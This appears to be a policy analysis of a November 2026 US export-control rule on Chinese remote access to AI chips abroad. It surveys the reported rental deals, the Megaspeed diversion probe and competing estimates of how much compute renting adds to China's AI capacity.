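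American sites might still matter if they are linked to overseas ones. When a company with linked data centers in Virginia and Tokyo orders more chips for Tokyo, the chips that Chinese customers use in Virginia might count toward the threshold. The phrase "wherever located" would allow that interpretation. The company would then need a license for the Tokyo order, but it could keep serving its Chinese customers from Virginia without one.

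The startup in Hangzhou that rented 2,000 H100s in Virginia in October 2026 can therefore do the same today. Those chips total about 31.6 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold, and they would need a license in Malaysia or Japan. The rule also gives Chinese companies a reason to move their rentals to the United States. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) aims in part to close this gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the act as an attempt to bring some foreign use of US-hosted compute under export control authority.

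### American companies abroad and the five listed countries

Section 744.24 covers US companies' data centers abroad because it depends on the location of the customers' headquarters, not the operator's. If Microsoft wants to install new B200s in Japan and knows that the site will give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP, the shipment needs a license, just as it would for a Japanese operator.

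The exemption for companies with US headquarters applies to a separate requirement covering Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Advanced chips sent to these countries, or transferred within them, now need a license even if the data center has no Chinese customers. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to places or users that the license rules were meant to exclude. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

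This license is not needed if the company the chips are for, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, provided that the supplier reports the transaction. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company in Johor therefore has an advantage over a Malaysian competitor there, which must apply for a license even if all its customers are Malaysian banks. The exemption for recommender systems applies only to § 744.24, so it does not help the competitor.

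The two requirements together produce the following results for new shipments of advanced chips, leaving recommender systems aside:

| Data center receiving the chips | License needed if Chinese customers will exceed the threshold? | License needed otherwise? |
|---|---|---|
| In Virginia | No | No |
| In Japan, with an American or Japanese operator | Yes | No |
| In Malaysia, with an American operator | Yes | No, if the supplier files reports |
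| In Malaysia, with a Malaysian operator | Yes | Yes |

BIS also restored its older license requirements for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The AI Diffusion Rule had left those requirements in doubt.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It says those countries could face import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system, while the people and companies involved could face Entity List designations and temporary export bans. BIS aims the threat at governments because it has few officials abroad and local authorities can most easily inspect a data center.

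Another part of the rule concerns chips that Chinese companies design themselves. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS has reduced the ways they can show this when the designer is located in, or has a parent company headquartered in, a country to which AI chip exports need a license. Without this change, a Chinese company that could no longer rent Nvidia chips might have tried to have its own chips made abroad.

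### How the rule came about

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the rule was directed and written not by BIS but by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. This is highly unusual. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan.

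Before the rule's release, however, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was finalizing it, citing two people familiar with the process. The two accounts are compatible if Treasury and the National Security Council took over or rewrote a draft that Commerce had begun, but BIS did not explain how the work was divided.

The Treasury and Commerce departments were in open conflict at the time. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents compute to Chinese customers, and US officials suspect it of diverting chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that President Trump acknowledged the tension on November 16.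 He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it". Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its contents. Lawyers and journalists had expected a remote access rule for some time, and the House had already passed RASA. The timing was awkward for diplomacy because BIS released the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year during a fragile trade truce.

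BIS issued the 132-page document as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. Johnson presents this as a sign of haste and notes that agencies often reserve the procedure for emergencies. But BIS also used it for the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and ECRA lets the agency skip the usual advance notice. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment, four weeks before the deadline for existing services. Operators will therefore probably have to decide about their Chinese contracts before they know whether BIS will change the threshold.

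### Reactions and the dispute over earlier data centers

China's Commerce Ministry objected at once, warning on November 17 that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

In the United States, discussion quickly turned to the rule's practical effects. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, discusses the implications for industry and competition with China. Morrison Foerster told clients that the industry had generally expected some of the changes, but that the unexpected ones would have major implications. It advised data center operators, cloud providers and chip companies to review their customer checks and contracts, and to consider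 raising their concerns with BIS directly or through trade associations.

The firm also told them to assess their enforcement risk. That risk depends partly on the rule's statements about earlier data centers with Chinese customers, which the firm considers contestable. A good deal of money could depend on who is right. BIS says the law already required a license before November for advanced chips exported "for" companies headquartered in China. If that includes chips a Malaysian operator bought to rent to a Chinese client, some of the largest clusters in Southeast Asia may have been unlawful from the day the chips arrived. The government generally has five years to bring a case, so it could still pursue shipments dating back to October 2022, when the first AI chip controls were introduced.

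Operators have a strong defense because BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and a court might be reluctant to punish companies for relying on that. The defense is weaker for an operator that had promised its whole cluster to one Chinese client before ordering the chips.

The 90-day deadline makes the dispute urgent. To get a license for an existing service, an operator has to tell BIS which Chinese companies it serves and with how many chips. If BIS considers the original shipments unlawful, the application could give BIS much of the evidence against the operator or its suppliers. An operator can avoid applying by dropping its Chinese customers before February 17, but that would not excuse any past violation.

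## Who rents, from whom and where

ByteDance (which created TikTok), Tencent and Alibaba account for most of the large rentals on public record. Neither they nor their suppliers usually announce the contracts, so the evidence comes from company filings, tender documents, customs records and people who spoke to journalists anonymously. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that even BIS was still mapping how Chinese AI companies lawfully rent chips abroad in August 2026.

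### Data centers in the United States

ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle in 2024, according to two people with knowledge of the arrangement cited in The Information's *China's Nvidia Loophole* (Gardizy, 2024). The article also reported that China Telecom, a state-owned phone carrier, had sought a similar deal with other cloud companies. Two small American cloud companies refused to rent H100s to ByteDance and China Telecom because the deals seemed to violate the spirit of the chip restrictions, according to Engadget.

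ByteDance still seems to be the main Chinese customer on US soil. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, estimates that by the end of 2026 the company will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from US cloud companies. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a range of 10,000 to 200,000 around that estimate, which shows how little outsiders know about these contracts. Even 10,000 chips would be about 30 times the compute that now triggers the license requirement overseas.

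ByteDance may be renting some of this capacity to choose videos for TikTok's American users rather than for Chinese AI models. It still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business, and Oracle has stored the app's American user data since 2022.

A Chinese company can also run its own data center in the United States. Alibaba and Tencent both have sites there. Gardizy reported, citing one person involved in the talks, that in 2024 both companies discussed with Nvidia how they might get restricted chips for US data centers. This doesn't show that any chips were delivered. The export rules would not have prevented the sale, because the United States is the one country where a Chinese company can own Nvidia's newest chips without an export license.

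### American cloud companies' services and foreign sites

The best evidence on smaller customers comes from Chinese public tenders. In August 2024 Reuters reported on more than 50 tender documents from the previous year, in which at least 11 Chinese state-linked entities sought access to restricted US technology through cloud services. Four of them named Amazon's cloud, which they planned to use through Chinese intermediaries. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, the services were located in third countries.

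The sums were small. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon account that gave it access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Amazon's list price for a server with eight H100s was then about $98 an hour, so the money would have paid for about 12 days on one. Sichuan University wanted to buy 40 million tokens (units of text) from OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, which would have let it use the models without renting chips.

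Tenders are good evidence of what a buyer wanted, but not always of what it bought. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on Amazon's services but later said it had not gone through with the purchase. The tenders therefore show that state-linked institutions knew about the cloud route and considered it routine enough to advertise in public, but not that anyone trained a large model this way.

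Industry analysts, including the research firm SemiAnalysis, have reported since early 2025 that Oracle leases large data centers in Johor mainly to serve ByteDance. This may be one of the largest cases, but it is also one of the less well documented, because the number of chips and the price are not public.

Other American companies are expanding in the region. The Carnegie Endowment puts the hyperscalers' investment in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. It expects much of Southeast Asia's new compute to serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it under contracts of five to seven years.

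### Foreign operators with American chips

Tencent's deal with Datasection, a Japanese neocloud, is the most widely reported rental. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as a $1.2 billion agreement for 15,000 B200 chips. The original Financial Times report, which Wccftech quotes, is more cautious, saying that one large customer signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips, and that the customer deals with Datasection through a third party. Unnamed people identified that customer as Tencent.

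Datasection had announced that the chips would go to data centers in Sydney as well as Osaka, for one of the world's largest cloud companies, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Asianet News' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* reports that when journalists asked Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, whether the customer was Tencent, he answered, "I don't say yes; I don't say no". The contracts are well established, but the evidence for Tencent's role comes from anonymous sources.

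Nobody seems to have broken the law. The OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in its AI incident database, notes that the deal did not violate the rules at the time. Nvidia said the rules allowed such clouds "by design".

A company filing provides firmer evidence that ByteDance rented chips in Norway. Nscale, a British neocloud, rented more than 2,000 B200s to Spring (SG), a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance that accounted for 73% of Nscale's 2025 revenue. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, found that Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly. A supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. The chips are in Glomfjord, a small industrial town in northern Norway, according to Seglsten (2026), in *Tiktok-eier utnytter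 smutthull ved Nscales datasenter i Norge*.

Nscale's Chinese business has since grown. The Financial Times reports that Nscale has leasing deals worth about $3 billion with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, and the newspaper's sources say Tencent will use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia. AIAIAI.FYI's summary of that report, *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), labels the story a rumor. The Norwegian rental is much better documented than the Indonesian one.

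ByteDance's largest reported deal with a foreign operator is in Malaysia. Zuhair's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance* describes access through a Malaysian cloud provider. The Wall Street Journal identified the provider in March 2026 as Aolani Cloud and reported plans for about 36,000 B200s, in hardware worth more than $2.5 billion. The planned chips would total about 1.3 billion TPP, more than 100 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

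Smaller Chinese companies also rent abroad, and evidently can get clusters large enough for serious training. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup far less prominent than ByteDance, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought the chips in 32 server racks for about $100 million.

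Alibaba and ByteDance both train their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie does not link Alibaba's training to a particular provider, but corporate records show that one of Alibaba's suppliers in the region is Megaspeed, which is now under criminal investigation.

### Megaspeed and the difference between renting and diversion

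Renting gives a customer only the use of a chip. Diversion means sending the chip itself to a buyer or place that the license rules exclude, which has been illegal since the chip controls began. Some restricted chips do reach China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the research organization C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace several routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through third countries.

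Lawful renting and diversion can look much the same in trade records, because both begin with a foreign company importing many Nvidia chips and a Chinese company paying it. Megaspeed fits this description. It was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International, a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It later became a cloud company and a large buyer of Nvidia chips.

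The payments from Alibaba are fairly well established. In January 2024 Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed, and that June it paid up to nearly $474 million in advance. Bloomberg found the agreement and the payment in Singapore corporate records, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*. Megaspeed put up shares in its Malaysian unit as collateral, and its imports of Nvidia chips began within a week of the payment.

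A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit on rented compute. Such a deposit would be normal, because neoclouds often wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips. The timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit a scheme to buy chips on behalf of a Chinese company. To tell the two apart, investigators would have to establish where the chips went and who controlled them.

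US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, and Rogelberg puts their value at $7.5 billion or more. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

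Singapore's police investigated Alice Huang for offenses connected with suspected false declarations about server purchases, but found insufficient evidence. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, and Singapore has barred her from returning. It is still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It has also said it is examining its own export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

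On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies, including Apex, to the Entity List. News coverage, such as Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026), presented this as a response to the Nvidia scandal. BIS cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips, but it does not say in the listing that a diversion occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will fight the decision.

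The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Listings aimed at buyers of AI chips often carry a footnote that extends them to foreign-made products containing US technology, but this one does not. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether it could stop Megaspeed from buying chips made in Taiwan. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that BIS rejected that reading because its existing rules already cover AI chips shipped anywhere abroad. BIS seems to be right, since the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing applies worldwide.

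Alibaba's contract with Megaspeed does not prove smuggling, and the allegations against Megaspeed do not make ByteDance's rental in Norway suspect. A Chinese company that can lawfully use Blackwell chips over a network has less reason to smuggle them. But a smuggler can also plausibly claim that thousands of chips imported into Malaysia or Indonesia are there to be rented out.

### Why most of the renting happened abroad

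Chinese companies could rent American chips in US data centers all along, but Rogelberg reports that they get only about 13% of their remote access to those chips there.

One likely reason is fear of surveillance. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese companies probably prefer third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside US borders. This is an inference, since Chinese companies rarely explain such choices in public, but a plausible one. A company that trains a model on rented chips has to put its code, training data and eventually the model's weights on someone else's machines. US law also lets the government compel American cloud companies to hand over foreigners' communications for intelligence purposes. This might favor foreign operators such as Datasection and Nscale over American ones, although it evidently did not stop ByteDance from using Oracle.

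Capacity also matters, because Chinese customers in the United States compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and other American developers for the same clusters. Neoclouds abroad often buy chips for a particular customer once they have a long contract or a deposit, so the customer gets new capacity instead of waiting for existing capacity to become available. ByteDance reportedly planned to spend $7 billion renting chips outside China in 2025. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, was negotiating with data center operators in Southeast Asia and the Middle East for access to Blackwell chips, according to Verdict. Tom's Hardware doubted that the Middle East and Asia had nearly 615,000 H100s for rent, the number it associated with that budget. Operators would have had to build much of the capacity first.

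Price probably mattered less. A news item on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, gives figures for part of Datasection's Osaka site, where the company agreed to buy 5,000 B200s for $272 million and had a three-year contract worth $406 million to support the purchase. If the contract covers exactly those chips, around the clock, the customer pays about $3.09 per chip per hour:

$406,000,000 ÷ (5,000 chips × 3 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $3.09

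That is close to what American neoclouds were charging for long B200 contracts at the time, so the customer does not seem to have chosen Osaka to save money. Over three years, it is paying about one and a half times the purchase price of the chips, though this also covers the building, the electricity and the operator's profit.

Long contracts also carry political risk. In 2024, some American providers refused Chinese customers even when the law allowed them to accept, and Congress could prohibit Chinese companies from renting in the US while a contract was still running. A foreign operator may have seemed safer, but the November 2026 rule has since shown that the US government can regulate its chips too. For companies that serve users in Southeast Asia, a nearby data center also responds faster than one in Virginia.

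### Which deals the November 2026 rule affects

The table lists the main rentals in the order of the three meanings of "US cloud". "Yes" means new chips for the service need a license, and an operator already providing it needs one by February 17, 2027. The entries are for customers that use more compute than the threshold allows and are not running an exempt recommender system.

| Customer and provider | Place | Chips reported | Evidence | Does the rule apply? |
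|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, US cloud companies | United States | Equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips | Researchers' estimate | No |
| ByteDance, Oracle | Johor, Malaysia | Not public | Analysts' reports | Yes |
| Tencent, Datasection | Osaka and Sydney | Much of 15,000 Blackwell chips | Company announcements; unnamed sources for Tencent's role | Yes |
| ByteDance, Nscale | Glomfjord, Norway | More than 2,000 B200s | Company filing | Yes |
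| Tencent, Nscale | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | Unnamed sources | Yes |
| ByteDance, Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s planned | Press report | Yes |
| INF Tech, Indosat | Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Press report | Yes |
| Alibaba, Megaspeed | Southeast Asia | Not public | Corporate records; unnamed source for the purpose | Yes, if the service continues |

The rule covers indirect access, so it applies to the Tencent deal even though Datasection uses a third party. In Johor, Oracle cannot rely on being headquartered in the US, because that helps only with the separate license for the five listed countries. Nscale, Aolani and Indosat would need to satisfy both requirements for new chips in Malaysia or Indonesia. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect can still arrive until December 21, 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

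A $28,000 account like Shenzhen University's would still fall far below the threshold of about 760 H100s, whichever country the servers were in.

Suppliers to Megaspeed and Apex now also need a license for any item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial, so Megaspeed can hardly expand its service lawfully. But the listing would not by itself stop Apex from renting chips in Virginia.

Chinese companies anticipated the restrictions. On November 12, Reuters reported that some were contacting data center operators to reserve capacity abroad and that one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing so. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story relied on three unnamed people. Nvidia had also begun to limit this business, telling foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according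 to Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026). Nscale would have failed that test in 2025, when one ByteDance subsidiary provided almost three quarters of its revenue.

SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or canceled since the rule came out. It forecasts that Chinese developers may now train more of their models in China and use overseas data centers mainly to run them, according to a summary by AIAIAI.FYI. That would make sense given the threshold, because small separate clusters are good enough for running models. Moving the training to Virginia would avoid the license requirement altogether, but a company that stayed away because of American surveillance would still have that concern.

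## How much computing power renting adds

Renting gave Chinese companies a little over 50% more compute than they owned, according to the most detailed public estimate, from April 2026. Cloud companies do not publish how many chips they rent to Chinese customers, so the true figure could be a third or close to 100%.

The sum itself is simple:

total compute = chips owned + chips rented

Owned chips are those Chinese companies bought legally from abroad, got from smugglers or designed themselves. Rented chips are those they use in data centers outside China. A startup in Hangzhou that rents from Alibaba in Beijing does not add to the total, because those chips already count as owned by Alibaba.

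Published estimates give rented computing power either as a percentage of what Chinese companies own or as a share of the total they own and rent. If the companies owned 100 chips and rented 50, the first figure would be 50% and the second would be a third. The percentages below are relative to what the companies own, unless the text says otherwise.

Estimates also depend on whether they count the computing power Chinese companies use or the amount they could rent. What they could rent is much larger, because it includes every chip on the rental market that other customers are using now.

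### ChinaTalk's count of chips

In April 2026 Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at a newsletter on China and technology, tried to count every chip that Chinese companies had obtained by any means. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives these results:

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
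| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the roughly 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Renting is the largest of the four sources, and it adds about 56% to the other three:

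1,026,000 ÷ (460,000 + 452,000 + 904,000) ≈ 56%

As a share of the total, that is 36%.

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Almost half of it comes from about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because the H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed. Zakaria points out that the H20's fast memory may make it better than the H100 at running finished models, so measuring in H100e undervalues what China bought. The count also leaves out the H200, which reached China only later in 2026.

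Huawei made about three quarters of the domestic compute. The number of chips is fairly well known from company reports, but if the chips do less useful work than their rated speed suggests, Chinese companies effectively own less compute and renting adds proportionally more.

The smuggling estimate is much weaker. It combines about 140,000 chips for 2024, a figure from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, with a simulated 312,000 H100e for 2025. Zakaria's simulation originally produced 240,000. Zakaria raised that by 30% because of a single case reported afterwards, in which executives of Supermicro, an American server maker, allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

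### How the estimate of rented chips works

ChinaTalk calls the figure for rented computing power "the mother of all uncertainties". The figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. Zakaria gave each input, such as the number of chips in a particular cluster, a range of plausible values. The program picked a random value for each input, added the values up and repeated this many times. The middle result is the estimate, and 90% of the results fall within the published range.

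The inputs include overseas clusters dedicated to Chinese companies, such as Tencent and Alibaba projects across Southeast Asia. Oracle's site for ByteDance in Johor affects the result most. Zakaria also used tender documents and press reports to set ranges for other data centers in the United States, Europe and Asia, and added a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals.

A simulation like this shows how far the answer could vary given the inputs, but it cannot make the inputs more accurate, and few of them are firm. The overseas deals with reported chip counts, from Aolani's planned cluster in Malaysia to INF Tech's in Jakarta, total about 61,000 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100e, so these deals provide roughly 150,000 H100e, or 15% of Zakaria's estimate, even if every planned chip is in place. The other 85% has to come from sites without a public chip count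 and from the multiplier. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

The estimate also doesn't distinguish between the chips Chinese companies use and the chips they can access. Zakaria notes that American customers could presumably use some of the same remote chips, unless Chinese companies had reserved them.

The published 90% range for the total looks too wide. It is almost exactly what you get by adding up the low ends of the four sources (about 1.75 million H100e) and the high ends (about 4.8 million). Unless the errors are linked, all four estimates are unlikely to be far too low at once, or far too high. The extra width is probably harmless here, because the simulation doesn't account for mistakes in its own assumptions.

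An official Chinese figure offers a partial check on Zakaria's estimates. A government speech, cited by a reader of the article, put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, about what one H100 performs on 16-bit numbers. If the officials counted 16-bit operations, their figure comes to about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million total for Zakaria's three categories of owned chips. If they counted 8-bit operations, it comes to about 0.8 million. Assuming the officials counted only machines in China, their figure can't be used to check the estimate of rented chips.

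### A check from the demand side

Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, published by ChinaTalk the day after Zakaria's article, estimates how much compute Chinese AI companies need. Zakaria and Corvino did not compare numbers until both had finished. Corvino's estimate, made in three steps, is also 2.8 million H100e.

Corvino first estimated that running finished models for chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendations, surveillance and other uses would take 237,000 H100e operating continuously. Chips that serve users are partly idle, for example at night, so Corvino assumed that they work at 55% of capacity. At that rate, China would need about 431,000 H100e for these uses.

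To estimate training needs, Corvino took the 2.8 million chip hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, raised the number by half in case the company had understated it, and scaled it up to cover all the large Chinese developers, with an allowance for experiments and failed runs. This gave 298 million H100e hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% of capacity, each chip supplies 2,336 hours a year, and China needs about 128,000 H100e for training.

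Together these chips come to about 558,000 H100e, which Corvino treats as the minimum. The last step assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, because many are in transit, in reserve or in clusters that are not yet fully running:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The total depends heavily on the 20% figure. It would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Corvino chose the range from conversations and common estimates, and says utilization needs more research.

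The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle overnight or between training runs, yet Corvino justifies the 20% partly by pointing to training hardware that is idle between runs. On average, only about 271,000 H100e are at work in this model, with 237,000 serving users and about 34,000 training, if the training hours are spread over the whole year. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half of Corvino's total.

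The match between the two articles is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. It would not confirm the amount of renting even if both totals were right to within 30%. Chinese companies own 1.8 million H100e, so if demand is 2.8 million, they must be renting 1 million. But they are renting less than 100,000 if demand is 1.9 million, and 3.8 million if it is 5.6 million.

### What Chinese companies could rent

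A month later, King's post for The Substrate, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026), set a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of about 9 million.

The upper bound is an estimate of the total compute on the rental market, regardless of who uses it. King started with the roughly 20 million H100e of American-designed AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. He excluded sales to China and to companies that do not provide cloud services, which left about 16 million. Removing compute that cloud providers have set aside for leading American AI developers left about 11 million. Finally, King sorted through Nvidia's smaller customers, which are grouped as "Other" in Epoch AI's data, and this reduced the total to 9 million.

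Chinese companies could reach this bound only if they rented all of those chips. They would then be renting five times as much compute as ChinaTalk estimates they own. King does not suggest that this is happening, and calls the bound outsized compared with what journalists have reported.

King based the lower bound of 670,000 on rentals that investigative journalists have uncovered, and thinks the true amount is probably close to this figure if the reports are accurate. That seems a little low as a best guess, since journalists must have missed some contracts. But 670,000 is not a firm minimum, because press reports often give the planned size of a cluster, and the actual cluster can be smaller or arrive late.

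### Why the percentages differ

According to King, even a modest share of US cloud compute could be adding more than 60% to China's AI compute, and the rented equivalent of about a million H100 chips, as estimated by ChinaTalk, would add at least 80%. Based on ChinaTalk's own figures, that same amount would add only 56%.

The difference comes from the estimates of how much computing power Chinese companies own. If 1 million rented H100e add at least 80%, Chinese companies can own at most 1.25 million, well below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. King may have left out smuggled chips, which would explain most of that gap. Without them, ChinaTalk's figure for owned compute falls to about 1.36 million and renting adds 75%. Epoch AI's figures, which King uses elsewhere in the post, imply that Chinese companies had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production. That total would fit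 both of King's percentages.

The total should include smuggled chips, because Chinese developers can train models on them too. Nobody knows how many there are, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (late April 2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's.

Epoch AI's researchers ran two simulations to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which alleged that chips totaling about 282,000 H100e had been diverted or gone missing. The researchers reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of diversion comes to light. This gave 530,000. The second simulation used estimates of how many vendors sell smuggled chips inside China and how much each one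 sells, and gave 700,000. Averaging the two simulations produced the median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

With Epoch AI's median in place of ChinaTalk's, total Chinese compute rises from 2.8 to about 3.05 million H100e, and renting adds slightly less:

1,026,000 ÷ (460,000 + 660,000 + 904,000) ≈ 51%

At the low end of Epoch AI's range renting adds 62%, and at the high end 35%.

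The two kinds of estimate can also overlap, so adding up figures from different researchers could count the same chips twice. Epoch AI's list of allegations includes about 50,000 chips that Megaspeed imported but that were missing when Nvidia catalogued the company's sites. Alibaba was reportedly renting compute from Megaspeed. The missing chips may belong in the rented total if they are running in a data center that nobody catalogued, but they belong in the smuggled total if they are in China.

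SemiAnalysis believes that smuggling is larger still. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) uses the firm's model of where AI chips go to estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 1.2 million H100s. The number of H100e would be higher if many of the chips are Blackwells, which do more arithmetic per kilowatt. With 1.2 million smuggled H100e, renting would add 40%. But the 1.5-gigawatt estimate dates from November 2026, and the other figures mostly describe the end of 2025.

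More recent totals lower the percentage further. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated that 24% of Chinese AI companies' compute came from renting Nvidia chips abroad and 22% from smuggled chips, according to the Korean news report *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026). The think tank expected total Chinese compute to reach 4.6 million H100e by the end of 2026, including about 1 million rented. A 24% share of the total means renting adds about 32% to the compute Chinese companies get from other sources.

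| Estimate | Rented (H100e) | Owned (H100e) | What renting adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 1.03 million | 1.82 million | 56% |
| ChinaTalk without smuggled chips | 1.03 million | 1.36 million | 75% |
| ChinaTalk with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | 1.03 million | 2.02 million | 51% |
| King's lower bound, with ChinaTalk's owned chips | 0.67 million | 1.82 million | 37% |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2026 | About 1.1 million | About 3.5 million | 32% |

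Most of the variation between estimates comes from the number of owned chips. Researchers largely agree that Chinese companies rent about a million H100e, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because their estimates share sources. ChinaTalk and King both build on Epoch AI's chip data, King cites ChinaTalk, and all the estimates depend on the same few press reports about the largest clusters.

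### How much is on US soil

The Center for Technology and Statecraft's December 2026 study, which identifies six routes by which Chinese companies get compute, is the source of the 13% share for the United States. Rogelberg reports that most of that share is ByteDance's 60,000 or so top Blackwell chips. At 2.5 H100e each, that is:

60,000 × 2.5 = 150,000 H100e

The study's range of 10,000 to 200,000 chips becomes 25,000 to 500,000 H100e.

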